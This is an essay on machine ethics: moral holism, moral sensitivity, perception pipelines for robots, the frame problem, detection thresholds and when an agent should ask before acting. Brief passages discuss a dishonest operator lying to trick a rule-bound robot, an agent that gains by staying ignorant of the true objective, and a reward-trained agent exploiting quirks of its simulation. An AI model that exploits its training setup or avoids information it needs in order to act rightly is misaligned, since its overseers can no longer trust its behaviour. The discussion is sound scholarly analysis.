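According to Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons, a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. This implies that if a programmer tried to avoid these questions by listing every morally relevant feature and which way each one counts, the list could always go wrong.

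The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with the example of a funny remark. The fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it might be a reason to keep quiet, and the funnier the remark, the stronger that reason. Dancy and others have names for the ways context can alter a reason. The first three examples below come from the encyclopedia, and the last is invented.

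| Part of the context | Effect on the reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler | Allows it to count | The audience will appreciate the joke |
| Defeater | Stops it counting | The joke is offensive |
| Intensifier | Strengthens it | The mood is needlessly sombre |
| Attenuator | Weakens it | Most of the audience has heard the joke |

A defeated reason, unlike an outweighed one, has no weight. If a joke's offensiveness defeats its humour, the humour does not count even slightly in the joke's favour.

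The opposite view, which Dancy calls atomism, is that a reason counts the same way wherever it occurs. Lindner and colleagues' planners are atomistic in practice, since they give each fact a fixed value and add the values up. If the resident's enjoyment is worth +2, it is still worth +2 when she enjoys watching the robot frighten her neighbour.

Holism could also make a list far too long. For 20 features, an atomist needs 20 numbers, one for each feature. But if each feature's effect could depend on all the others, as holism allows, a programmer might have to judge more than a million combinations.

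In *Moral Particularism*, Hooker (1999) criticizes the view that morality does not depend on principles, but he explains its appeal well. He notes that the best decisions often seem to come from sensitive people who pay close attention to the details, and that every attempt to reduce morality to a strictly ranked list of rules has been implausible. The childcare robot that kept the only toy to itself, because its highest-ranked value was equality, is a small example of how such a ranking can fail.

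### The generalist reply

One answer from generalists, who think morality is best understood through principles, is to include the context in the reason. The real reason to make the remark is then that it is funny, inoffensive and welcome, and this always counts in favour of making it. But reasons then become so detailed that the same one may seldom occur twice.

A better answer is to accept holism and deny that it rules out principles. Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Pekka Väyrynen point out that the enablers and defeaters may themselves follow rules. On one reading, Kant combined holism with a principle, since he thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when the happiness is compatible with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. If each of the 20 features depended on only two others, it would need one value for each of their four combinations, so the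 whole list would need 80 numbers instead of a million.

Dancy objects that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit would be "cosmic accidents". An engineer could use an accidental pattern in familiar cases but would have little reason to trust it in new ones. McKeever and Ridge reply that wise people do manage in new cases, and that they couldn't unless a limited number of features interacted in regular ways. Their critics say this exaggerates how well even wise people cope in completely unfamiliar situations.

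Holism is only the claim that a feature could change direction, and some features may never do so. It is therefore compatible with having a list of features, though it counts against treating the list as final. Dancy allows that some features have a default direction. Pain, for example, is bad by default, so only the cases where it isn't bad need further explanation. A programmer could record such defaults with their known exceptions and let people add more. A machine would still need moral sensitivity to apply words on the list such as "offensive".

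### Rest's four components

Psychologists have asked what has to happen for a person to act morally. In the 1980s, James Rest proposed four components, the first of which is moral sensitivity. The table applies them to the frightened resident on the bridge.

| Component | What it involves | How the robot could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Moral sensitivity | Recognising that the situation has morally relevant features and who may be affected | It registers only a slower pace |
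| Moral judgement | Working out what ought to be done | It recognises her fear but concludes that punctuality matters more |
| Moral motivation | Putting that conclusion ahead of other aims | It concludes that it should stop, but its reward for punctuality wins |
| Moral character | Carrying the decision through | It stops, then sets off again when a passer-by complains |

*Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* calls the last two components intent and behaviour. It describes sensitivity as distinct from ethical reasoning and a prerequisite for it. The components can still influence each other. For example, someone who realises that helping would ruin her afternoon may persuade herself that nobody needs help.

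McDowell would object to Rest's separation of perceiving from acting, because he holds that a person who fails to act well cannot have seen the situation quite as a virtuous person would. A contrary desire has clouded her view. Whether or not this is right about people, Rest's model suits machines better. A program can correctly report that the resident is frightened and still keep walking, and its designers need to know which part to repair.

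Researchers do not agree on what moral sensitivity covers. *Moral sensitivity of nursing students* collects definitions that range from an immediate, intuitive perception of a vulnerable patient to the ability to frame an ethical issue. *Moral sensitivity in business* requires a person to both identify a moral issue and give it some importance, a test Theresa would arguably fail. It also describes a study by Jennifer Jordan in which managers and academics read ambiguous stories about work. Compared with the academics, the managers were less likely to pick out the moral issues than the business ones. Jordan attributes this to managers' far greater practice with business problems, which guides their attention.

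### Endsley's three levels

Rest's model says that sensitivity comes first but gives little detail about its parts. A model from a different field is more helpful here. Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with complex equipment, defined situation awareness in 1988, and researchers have since applied the idea to pilots, air traffic controllers and anaesthetists. It has three levels:

1. Perception: noticing the relevant elements of the situation. A pilot reads that the fuel is low.
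2. Comprehension: understanding what they mean together. With this headwind, the fuel will not last to the destination.
3. Projection: predicting what will happen next. In twenty minutes the nearest alternative airport will also be out of range.

In Endsley's model, what an element means depends on the operator's goals. This works for a pilot who wants to land safely, but moral features are often unrelated to the task. For a machine delivering blood, a crying child in a corridor is relevant to the task only as an obstacle. A moral version of the model therefore has to define relevance by what matters to anyone the situation affects, including people the machine has no instructions about.

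Critics have also complained that explanations based on situation awareness can be circular. Investigators infer from a bad decision that the operator lost awareness, then use that loss to explain the decision. Testers could make the same mistake with a machine that acts badly, blaming its perception when any of Rest's four components might be at fault. They therefore need evidence of what the machine detected that doesn't depend on what it then did.

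### Ethical situational awareness

"Ethical situational awareness" has no settled definition. A workable one is noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, understanding why they matter, and foreseeing how they will develop. This definition uses Endsley's three levels to spell out Rest's first component.

Perceiving morally relevant features is different from what AI safety researchers usually mean by "situational awareness", which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as that it is a language model or that someone is testing it. A model could know it was in a test and still overlook a person in trouble, or notice the person without knowing that the scene was artificial.

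To test the definition, suppose the home-care robot is bringing the resident her soup. Her nephew is at the table with a document. He has put a pen in her hand and is pointing to the bottom of the page. She glances at him before answering each question. Her reading glasses are on the windowsill in the next room.

| Level | What an aware robot would grasp | A failure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The pen, the glances and the missing glasses | It sees two people and a space for the bowl |
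| Understanding | She may be about to sign something she can't read, under pressure from someone she depends on | It notes that the glasses are in the wrong room and need tidying away |
| Foreseeing | She could sign within seconds, and the signature may be hard to undo | It plans to mention the glasses after lunch |

In all three failures, an observer would see only a robot serving soup. The definition distinguishes them, and each would need a different repair. The scene also shows why a fixed list of features would struggle. Missing glasses seldom matter morally, but they matter here because of the pen. They would hardly matter if the document were a birthday card for a cousin, and they would matter much less if the nephew had just read a contract aloud at her request.

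The definition does not fully separate sensitivity from judgement. The robot can recognise why the glasses matter only if it uses the principle that a signature means little when the signer doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and that principle already belongs to moral theory. A designer who wants the parts separate can limit the awareness component to reporting that her consent may be unsound, and let another component decide whether that justifies interrupting a family conversation. Foresight is harder to separate, because what happens next depends partly on what the robot does. If it fetches the glasses, she may read the page and decide not to sign.

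## Building moral perception into a machine

A robot has to start from pixels and audio to report that its resident's consent may be unsound. The steps are easier to follow in a simpler case, where a delivery robot is about to cross a bridge when somebody falls into the river.

1. Raw input: the camera records a grid of coloured points. If a pillar of the bridge hides the person, the grid contains no trace of them.
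2. Objects and events: a detection program marks one part of the image as a person and another as a river. It may miss someone whose head alone is showing, or mark a buoy as a person.
3. A proposition: the program combines its detections into a statement such as "a person is in the water". This can be false even if both detections are right, because somebody on the far bank may overlap the river in the image.
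4. A reason: a rule links the statement to a duty, so that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. The rule gives the wrong answer about someone swimming for fun, and no answer about a drowning dog.

Each step works only on the output of the one before, so mistakes tend to carry through to the end. If each of the four steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 92% of the time.

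In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz argues that robots must detect morally charged situations, but focuses on decisions and sets aside the perception needed to detect them. In one of the chapter's examples, a cat jumps onto a stopped robot vacuum cleaner. The cleaner starts up, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. The cleaner doesn't detect the injury, so it can't learn to avoid causing another one.

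### A perfect reasoner with false premises

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs points out that even a perfect ethical reasoner will do wrong if its input is false. To isolate the problem, Briggs imagines a robot whose only moral rule is not to knock down a tower of drinks cans that belongs to someone other than its operator. A red tower belongs to someone else, and the robot's dishonest operator wants it destroyed.

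The simplest version of the robot believes whatever the operator says. The operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the tower is green, and the robot drives into the tower. An improved version trusts its own sensors over the operator's word. The operator then says that the owner has given the tower away, and the robot knocks it down. Briggs next imagines a robot that stops believing anyone who has given it a forbidden order. This defeats the tricks, but the robot also won't believe honest users who forget which tower is which and try to explain their mistake.

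Although these robots are imaginary, the difficulty is real, because ownership, consent and promises can't be seen directly. A machine often has to learn about them from people, some of whom gain by lying. The nephew with the document, for example, could claim that his aunt read it yesterday. Briggs concludes that a robot needs to infer what people believe and intend, partly so that it can tell a lie from an honest mistake. The suggested method is to ask the user. A robot that has refused to hit the red tower and is then told to "go straight" could reply that this would knock the tower down. An honest user would apologise and withdraw the order.

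### Where the facts come from

In the oldest design, a person interprets the situation and gives the machine a proposition to reason from. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a program that learns from ethicists' judgements how to rank actions by features such as harm and privacy. People originally wrote its scenarios by hand. Its designers later connected it to a simulated care robot with six possible actions and a larger set of features. These include readiness, which depends mainly on battery charge that any robot can measure, and how much good an action does, which no sensor measures.

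In Arkin's ethical governor, an evidence module turns sensor readings, the mission map and other intelligence into logical statements. The perception system attaches a degree of certainty to each classification, and operators decide before the mission how much certainty each class requires. In one simulated test, a drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The evidence module reports an identified target close to a cultural landmark, and the governor blocks the strike because a rule forbids attacking such targets.

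The design's main advantage is that an engineer can read these statements and see which one was wrong. But the evidence Arkin's group lists for this test doesn't include a funeral. The rule applied because cemeteries count as cultural landmarks. If the soldiers had been burying someone in an unmarked field, the rule would not have protected them.

Later researchers adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease, who can lose control of their facial muscles, causing carers to misread them. The evidence module detects cues such as raised voices, and rules then choose a spoken comment or a gesture. A raised voice may mean anger or a flat battery in the patient's hearing aid. Dennis and Fisher propose a more general version, with a separate evidence module for each ethical feature and a central "arbiter" that reasons from the modules' outputs. Separate modules would allow for the different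 methods needed to measure a risk of collision and judge a threat to privacy, and engineers could verify the arbiter's logic separately from the evidence modules. The system would still miss any ethical feature that has no module.

Another approach is to direct the machine's attention before it forms any propositions. Berberich and Diepold borrow the saliency map from computer vision, which scores each part of an image for how much it stands out, often by adding up weighted features such as bright colour or unusual orientation. In a moral saliency map, an elderly woman boarding a bus would get a high score, and a higher one if every seat was taken. The weights have to interact, because if "no free seats" simply added points of its own, a bus full of healthy students would wrongly get a high score too.

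Programmers can set the weights by hand or train a network on recordings of eye movements to predict where people look. Berberich and Diepold suggest that similar methods could work for moral attention, though they haven't built such a system. They admit that it is hard to give reasons for what a trained map picks out. Eye movements also seem to be the wrong data. In Blum's subway case, John and Joan both see the woman with the shopping bags, but only Joan notices her discomfort. An eye tracker could record the same glance from both. A moral map would need to learn from people's reports of what they noticed.

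A learned classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled, and it assigns a label such as "needs help" directly from the image. Berberich and Diepold also suggest leaving out the labels and having a program group similar situations, in the hope that those requiring moral action end up together. This seems unlikely to work on appearance alone, because an aunt signing away her house looks much like one signing a birthday card.

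Either kind of system is hard to train on emergencies. They are rare, so a machine that learned only from real life would take a very long time to encounter enough of them. Staging them with real danger would be wrong, and removing the danger makes them less realistic. Berberich and Diepold think realistic simulations may be the best option.

### A robot that learns which facts are reasons

Dargasz used a simulation to test the step from proposition to reason. She turned her example of the delivery robot and the bridge into a seven-by-seven grid, where people follow fixed routes and one route passes a spot where the walker falls into the river. At each move, the program does the following.

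1. A labelling function reports which of two facts hold: B, a person is on the bridge, and D, a person is in the water.
2. Default rules link these facts to duties. B gives a duty not to push anyone off the bridge, and D gives a duty to rescue. A default rule's conclusion holds unless something overrides it.
3. The program checks whether any single action would satisfy both duties. If none would, the higher-ranked rule wins. If the robot has not learned a ranking, it picks one of the rules at random.
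4. If the duty to rescue stands, a neural network trained for rescues steers the robot. If only the duty not to push stands, the delivery network keeps steering, but a "shield" blocks any move that a third network scores as too likely to push someone.

The robot starts with no rules. When it makes a wrong move, the moral judge names the neglected duty and the fact behind it. Suppose the robot has one rule to rescue people and another to hold back for someone on the bridge, but no ranking between them. If it holds back while another person drowns, the judge responds that the robot should have attempted the rescue because a person was in the water. The program then ranks the rescue rule above the other and keeps that ranking in all later conflicts. Dargasz wants people to act as judges eventually, but in her experiments the judge was another program, which taught the robot to put rescue first.

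Dargasz compared this robot with an agent trained by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, which puts moral values into the reward. Each test had 1,000 episodes. Dargasz reported rescues as a share of the episodes in which someone was in the water. The number of those episodes varied because some episodes ended before anyone fell.

| Test | Reason-based robot: rescues | Reason-based robot: pushes | Reward-trained agent: rescues | Reward-trained agent: pushes |
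|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same world as in training | 631 of 631 | 44 | 874 of 874 | 0 |
| Dangerous spot moved after training | 99 of 396 | 0 | 61 of 791 | 7 |
| Person blocking one bridge moved to the other | No one to rescue | 438 | No one to rescue | 195 |

In the first test, the two duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and the robot pushed someone in each of them, as its ranking required. The reward-trained agent did better by waiting a moment for the bridge to clear, because in this world the drowning person could always last that long. It even went to the dangerous spot early and stood there until the walker fell in.

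Dargasz regards this as overfitting, meaning that the agent had learned the quirks of one simulation. A judge who doesn't know how long someone can stay afloat has good reason to put rescue first. This is a fair criticism of waiting at the dangerous spot, but it is less convincing as a defence of the 44 pushes. As Dargasz acknowledges, a real rescuer can often see whether a person has a few more seconds. Her robot can't use such evidence, because D is true both of someone treading water calmly and of someone going under.

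She also ran a version in which every episode began with the two duties in conflict, a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person off, and drowning was random. With a 10% chance of drowning at each move, the robot completed 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed someone off the bridge 456 times. With a 30% chance, it completed only 413 rescues and pushed someone off 450 times. The ranking stayed the same because neither B nor D includes any information about the odds.

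The other two tests in the table caused failures of a different kind. When the dangerous spot moved, the robot still concluded that it should attempt a rescue, but its rescue network often steered it to the old spot. When the person blocking a bridge moved, the network behind the shield treated walking into them as safe, because it had never been trained with anyone standing there. Recognising that a step would push somebody is also a perceptual task, and here it comes after the moral reasoning.

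The separate networks did make repairs easier. After the dangerous spot moved, a new rescue network was enough, whereas the reward-trained agent needed new reward weights and complete retraining. Adapting to the blocked bridge was harder. When only the shield's network was retrained, the robot stopped pushing people but completed just 586 of 1,000 deliveries, because its delivery network kept directing it to the blocked route. Retraining both networks solved the problem.

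None of these experiments tested whether the robot could notice a person in the water, because the simulator supplies B and D, which are always correct. The judge may cite only facts that the labelling function has already returned. Its corrections can teach the robot that one of these facts is a reason, but they can't teach it to notice a new kind of fact, such as a child crying on the bank.

### The frame problem

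Someone has to write the list of facts, and it is hard to say where the list should end. This is a version of the frame problem, which was originally the technical problem in logic of stating everything an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate rule for each item. Philosophers broadened it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly true as it acted, and Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-examine after an action.

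Dennett illustrated the problem with three robots. The first has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It knows the bomb is on the same wagon as the battery, but it pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. The second deduces the consequences of every action, and is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. The third is told to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it does nothing because it is busy listing thousands of them to ignore.

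Briggs shows the same problem with a moral rule. The tower robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower, but if the operator lines the robot up with the tower and says "go straight", it drives into the cans, because nobody told it that going straight can knock things over. A programmer can add that rule, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it. A robot that could also throw and repaint things would need far more rules, and one that checked every possible trick would have no time for anything else.

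Moral relevance makes the search harder because facts often matter only in combination. The missing reading glasses mattered because of the pen and the document. If a robot has 1,000 facts about a house, there are about 166 million sets of three. At a million sets a second, checking them all would take nearly three minutes, and the resident could have signed by then. Filtering out irrelevant facts first would save time, but the filter would have to judge the glasses without considering the pen, and the glasses look irrelevant on their own.

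Arkin proposed a simple precaution, a counter for simulated guilt. It rises whenever the robot detects that it has done something wrong, and the robot then acts more cautiously, even if nobody has found the cause. This works only if the robot detects the wrong, so a counter in the vacuum cleaner that hurt the cat would have stayed at zero.

People manage to notice relevant facts without checking every combination. In *What Does the Frame Problem Tell us About Moral Normativity?* (2009), the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that the frame problem supports the view that exceptionless general principles can't fully capture morality, and that people don't need such principles to master it. The second claim is more convincing because, as with McDowell's arguments, some set of principles might still fit the judgements of people who never consult them.

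Fodor argued that the frame problem shows computers could not model the most interesting activities of the mind. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* replies that his argument depends on a standard of rationality that nothing could meet, and that people should adopt one that can be met. The same reply seems right for ethics. People don't blame a carer for failing to consider every fact about the house. A reasonable standard for a robot would be to notice what a careful person in its position would notice, though designers would still have to find out what that is.

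### Do learned models avoid the problem?

A neural network such as an image classifier takes in the whole scene rather than working through a list of facts. It produces an answer in a fixed number of steps, whether one fact matters or three matter together, because training has already adjusted it to respond to some combinations of facts and not others. This is a strong reply to the worry about time, and it also means nobody has to write down every relevant fact in advance.

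The network may still respond to the wrong things. Dargasz's rescue network was fast and didn't search through facts either, but it had learned to go to a place instead of to a person. A network trained on thousands of kitchens might similarly learn that people on the floor need help, and then overlook someone having a stroke in a chair. More varied training makes such mistakes less common, but only for variations that someone thought to include or that happened to be in the data.

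A network also can't respond to what its input leaves out. If the reading glasses are in another room, more training won't help it find them in an image of the kitchen. When a network doesn't respond to a fact, its designers may not be able to tell whether it failed to detect the fact or treated it as unimportant. Briggs's tower robot was easily fooled, but anyone who read its program could find the missing rule.

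### Which mistakes to risk

Any detector will make some mistakes, and its designers can partly choose which kind. Suppose a robot checks 100,000 images of a river, and 1,000 of them show a person in the water. If its detector recognizes 98% of those 1,000, it misses 20, and even a flawless moral reasoner relying on it could respond to at most 980. Reasoning about the detector's report can't reveal the other 20, though looking again might reveal some of them.

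Most detectors produce a score, and the designer picks a cut-off above which it counts as a detection. With a lower cut-off, the detector finds more people but also raises more false alarms. The figures here are invented but follow a typical pattern.

| Cut-off | People found | People missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900 | 100 | 99 | 90% |
| Middle | 980 | 20 | 990 | 50% |
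| Low | 995 | 5 | 4,950 | 17% |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle finds 80 more people and causes 891 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra person found. Lowering it from middle to low finds 15 more people and causes 3,960 more false alarms, or 264 for each. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad it is to miss someone compared with responding to a false alarm, which the table does not show.

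Let M be the harm of missing a person, F the harm of a false alarm and p the probability that someone is in the water. Ignoring the image has an expected harm of p × M, and responding has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Responding is better when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should respond whenever p is above 0.1%. An engineer who leaves the cut-off at 50%, a common default, has in effect decided that letting someone drown is no worse than a wasted detour. (The formula also assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that one in a thousand images scored at 0.1% really does show a person.)

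The right cut-off also depends on what the robot will do next. Suppose the only way to the water is across an occupied bridge, and crossing has an even chance of pushing someone to their death. Crossing then causes half a death on average, whether or not anyone is in the water. Even if the rescue is certain to succeed, crossing is worthwhile only if p is above 50%. The same image could therefore justify calling the emergency services but not crossing the bridge. A detector that reports only "person in the water" or "no person in the water", like the labels in Dargasz's simulation, discards p, which the robot needs to choose between these actions.

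For a weapon, a false alarm can be worse than a missed detection, because someone may die if the governor wrongly classifies a civilian as a combatant. The governor should therefore require very high certainty to conclude that someone is a combatant, but little certainty to conclude that a civilian is nearby.

A single cut-off can also distribute mistakes unfairly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people in the river are adults and 100 are children. If the detector finds 99% of the adults and 89% of the children, it misses nine adults and eleven children. It still finds 98% of people overall, but more than half of those it misses are children. A lower cut-off for small figures would find more of them, but it would also raise more false alarms about dogs and floating bags.

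## Deciding whether to act, look or ask

A robot that is unsure what its camera shows can move closer, look again or ask somebody before it acts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the robot might learn and what it would then do differently.

Under partial observability, an agent cannot see the true state of the world and must estimate it from evidence. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, which extends the Markov decision process with a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the true state and the agent's last action. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and its policy maps each belief to an action.

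When the agent observes *o*, it updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

b′(s) = P(o | s) × b(s) ÷ Σ P(o | s′) × b(s′)

The sum covers every possible state s′. A state becomes more probable if the observation was likelier in that state than it was overall.

### The person lying down

Suppose the home-care robot sees its resident lying down and estimates a 90% chance that she is resting and a 10% chance that she has collapsed. The loss is 100 for ignoring a collapse and 4 for calling a needless ambulance. The robot can also ask if she is all right, which adds a loss of 0.5 because it may disturb her. If she has collapsed, she will not answer. If she is resting, there is still a 30% chance that she will not answer.

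| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore her | 0.1 × 100 | 10 |
| Call an ambulance | 0.9 × 4 | 3.6 |
| Ask, and call only if she is silent | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 4 | 1.58 |

The chance of silence is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. By Bayes' rule, silence raises the probability of a collapse to 0.1 ÷ 0.37, or 27%. The expected loss is then 2.92 for calling and 27 for ignoring her, so the robot calls. If she answers, the probability of a collapse falls to zero and the robot leaves her alone.

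The value of information is the improvement an agent can expect from choosing after it gets an answer instead of before. Here it is 3.6 − 1.08, or 2.52, so asking the question is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than that. If the robot would call an ambulance whatever she said, the value of information would be zero.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same calculation to language-model assistants in *Value of Information*. They argue that whether an assistant asks should depend on how ambiguous the request is, how bad a mistake would be and how much effort the question takes. Many existing systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 85%, the care robot would walk past its resident because it would be confident enough that she was resting. In tests on four kinds of task, with several values for the effort of a question, their method matched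 or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

### When the robot has no concept of the danger

Asking has value here only because the robot's list of possible states includes a collapse. If the list contained only "resting" and "exercising", ignoring her would carry no penalty in either state, so the robot would have no reason to accept the 0.5 penalty for asking. Her silence wouldn't help the robot detect a collapse, because it could only shift probability between the two listed states. A state that starts with probability zero also stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. Similarly, a robot with no concept of undue pressure has no reason to find out why the resident keeps glancing at her nephew.

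A designer could add a catch-all state, "something else is wrong". If this state has a 2% probability, always leaves her silent and carries a loss of 100 when ignored, then the expected loss is 2 for ignoring her and about 1.68 for asking, so the robot asks. But someone has to invent these figures for an unspecified danger. The same catch-all would also apply to every scene in the house, so the robot might question people all day.

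Starting a task can also reveal that information is missing. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential information from programming and database tasks and let AI agents ask for it. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop was. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the instructions. A machine with no questions at the start may not have explored enough, though exploring helps only if it can recognise a gap.

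### Treating ethics as part of the hidden state

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed that a machine could learn ethics in this way too. They assume there is one true ethical utility function, which scores actions by how good they are. The agent cannot observe this function, so it has to infer it from evidence such as people's answers, feedback or behaviour.

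Their first example, taken from Stuart Armstrong, is deliberately absurd. An agent believes that either baking cakes or killing people is ethical, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake one cake, kill three people or ask a companion who knows the answer. Baking the cake earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing the three people earns 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong act earns 0.

| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected value |
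|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent therefore asks. Armstrong had worried about agents that would avoid asking. Suppose an agent scores every future act by its present mixture of the two views, which values baking at 0.5 and killing at 1.5. Asking is equally likely to lead to baking or killing, so the agent values it at 1, the average of the two, and kills without asking because that scores 1.5. Abel and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the true objective fixed and changing only the agent's belief about it, so the agent cannot make its objective easier by staying ignorant.

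The result depends on the companion always being right. If the companion is right less than 75% of the time, the agent will kill even when told to bake, so it has no reason to ask. The agent also kills when it has nobody to ask, because the two ethical views share a scale on which killing happens to have the larger number. Ecoffet and Lehman designed their voting methods to avoid this problem.

In the second example, a robot must fetch an object from a burning room without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. A short route through the fire has a 70% chance of destroying the robot. A long route avoids the fire but has a 5% chance of losing the object. Asking costs 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire, but their published values support this only for some beliefs. If the owner prefers the object, the short route is worth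 6.5, and the long route is worth 5.7 either way. At even odds, asking is worth 5.6, slightly less than taking the long route at once. The robot should ask only if it is between about 62.5% and 97% sure that the owner prefers the object. (The 5.7 leaves out a penalty for losing the object. Including it makes asking slightly better at even odds.)

Abel and colleagues also say that their agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether they are wrong, because it avoids exploration that could have very bad results. This holds only if the agent already assigns a high enough probability to the experiments being terrible. Even then, finding the best policy is intractable for long problems, and for problems with no fixed end, no program can always find it.

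### Does maximising expected reward make a policy moral?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that a policy is moral if it is morally good, right or fitting, which has little to do with maximising expected reward. They accept that a true ethical utility function gives moral words a clear meaning in Abel and colleagues' model. But they think the agent adopts the policy of asking because it maximises expected reward, and that the policy is only incidentally moral. They also point out that the model implies that killing three people is the best thing to do in one of the states.

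The best reply is that the reward in this model is moral value, so the agent maximises expected moral value. An agent that doesn't know which act is right can still choose sensibly given its evidence, as Jill does when she prescribes the drug she knows isn't the best. The agent asks because the answer bears on what is right, and that connection hardly seems incidental.

This reply works only if the utility function represents morality, which we cannot verify mathematically. An agent that learned a bad function would maximise it just as efficiently. The reply also assumes that maximising expected value is the right response to uncertainty, which many duty-based theorists deny.

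### Duties to find out

Most people accept some duty to find things out before acting. *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* (Pongiglione, 2021) gives the example of checking that nobody is behind a car before reversing it. How far the duty extends is less clear. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all of one's beliefs seems poor advice, and that a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. A more promising idea is that people should inquire when doing so helps them fulfil their other duties.

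Holly Smith's *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* (2014) argues that this idea fails for theories in which a person's duties depend on their beliefs. Claire, a manager, has to lay off either Max or Mina. Justice requires her to lay off the less productive one or, if she doesn't know who that is, the most recent hire, Max. If she investigates, she will have a duty to lay off the less productive employee. If she doesn't, she will have a duty to lay off Max. She will do her duty either way, and Smith holds that she gains nothing by investigating, because fulfilling a duty one has created earns no moral credit. Similarly, a man choosing between looking after one friend's cat and another's goldfish need not promise to feed the cat just because that promise would be weightier.

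In *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, Swenson (2016) replies that the two cases differ. Laying off the less productive employee achieves the ideal of justice, while laying off the most recent hire only approximates it, so investigating lets Claire do better.

In *Duty and Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach keeps Smith's assumption about credit but still derives a duty to investigate, by using degrees of confidence instead of outright beliefs. Suppose laying off the right person scores 0 and laying off the wrong one scores about −1. If Claire thinks Max is as likely to be the right person as the wrong one, laying him off now has an expected score of about −0.5, while an accurate investigation would guarantee 0. This is the care robot's calculation applied to injustice. It seems the better reply, because Claire can also use it to work out how much trouble the investigation is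 worth. But it needs a number for each wrong, and Seth Lazar, who holds a duty-based view himself, says in *Duty and Doubt* that duty-based theorists have offered no systematic account of deciding under doubt.

### Delay, privacy and the burden on people

If each silence from the resident were independent, the care robot should, based on its figures, ask up to four times before calling an ambulance. But this ignores the harm of waiting. Suppose each question takes a minute, and each minute adds a loss of 10 if the resident has collapsed. Asking once is still worthwhile, because the total expected loss is 2.58, compared with 3.6 for calling at once. After one silence, asking again would raise the expected loss from 2.92 to about 4.08, so the robot should call. A second question is also less informative if the resident didn't hear the first because she had taken out her hearing aids.

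In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of delay by giving AI agents missing information at different points in long computer tasks. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on one set of tasks.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
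| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal late has already built the wrong thing. Agents that received information about the input very late did worse than agents that never received it. However, the groups were small, and late information about rules and limits still helped on a separate set of coding tasks.

Looking can also invade someone's privacy. Suppose the resident is behind a closed bathroom door, and opening it would settle the matter but carry a penalty of 2 for the loss of privacy. If knocking has a penalty of 0.5 and there is a 0.37 chance that she is silent, knocking first and opening the door only if she doesn't answer has a lower expected penalty of 0.5 + 0.37 × 2, or 1.24. It also usually spares her the intrusion. But if she has told the robot never to open the door, a penalty of 2 may be the wrong way to represent her refusal, and the robot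 should call for help instead.

If the robot asks every time she lies down, she may tire of the questions and stop answering. Suppose she comes to ignore 80% of them when she is resting. Silence then raises the probability of a collapse only from 10% to 12%, and asking first has an expected penalty of 3.38, hardly better than sending an ambulance every time. Dong and colleagues use a fixed penalty per question, which does not account for frequent questions making her silence less informative.

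### Ignorance that an agent chooses to keep

People sometimes avoid information because it would oblige them to act. *You Oughta Know* (Licon, 2025) describes Erica, who loves her designer heels and avoids reading about the sweatshop that made them because she suspects she would have to stop buying them. Licon argues that such strategic ignorance is wrong except in unusual cases. Ignorance is strategic only if the person could get the knowledge and is aware that it would move her to act, which excludes someone who has never heard of sweatshops.

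This behaviour is common in experiments. According to a summary of many studies published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 40% of participants chose not to learn how their decision would affect a partner. Having the option to stay ignorant reduced the share of generous choices from 55% to 39%.

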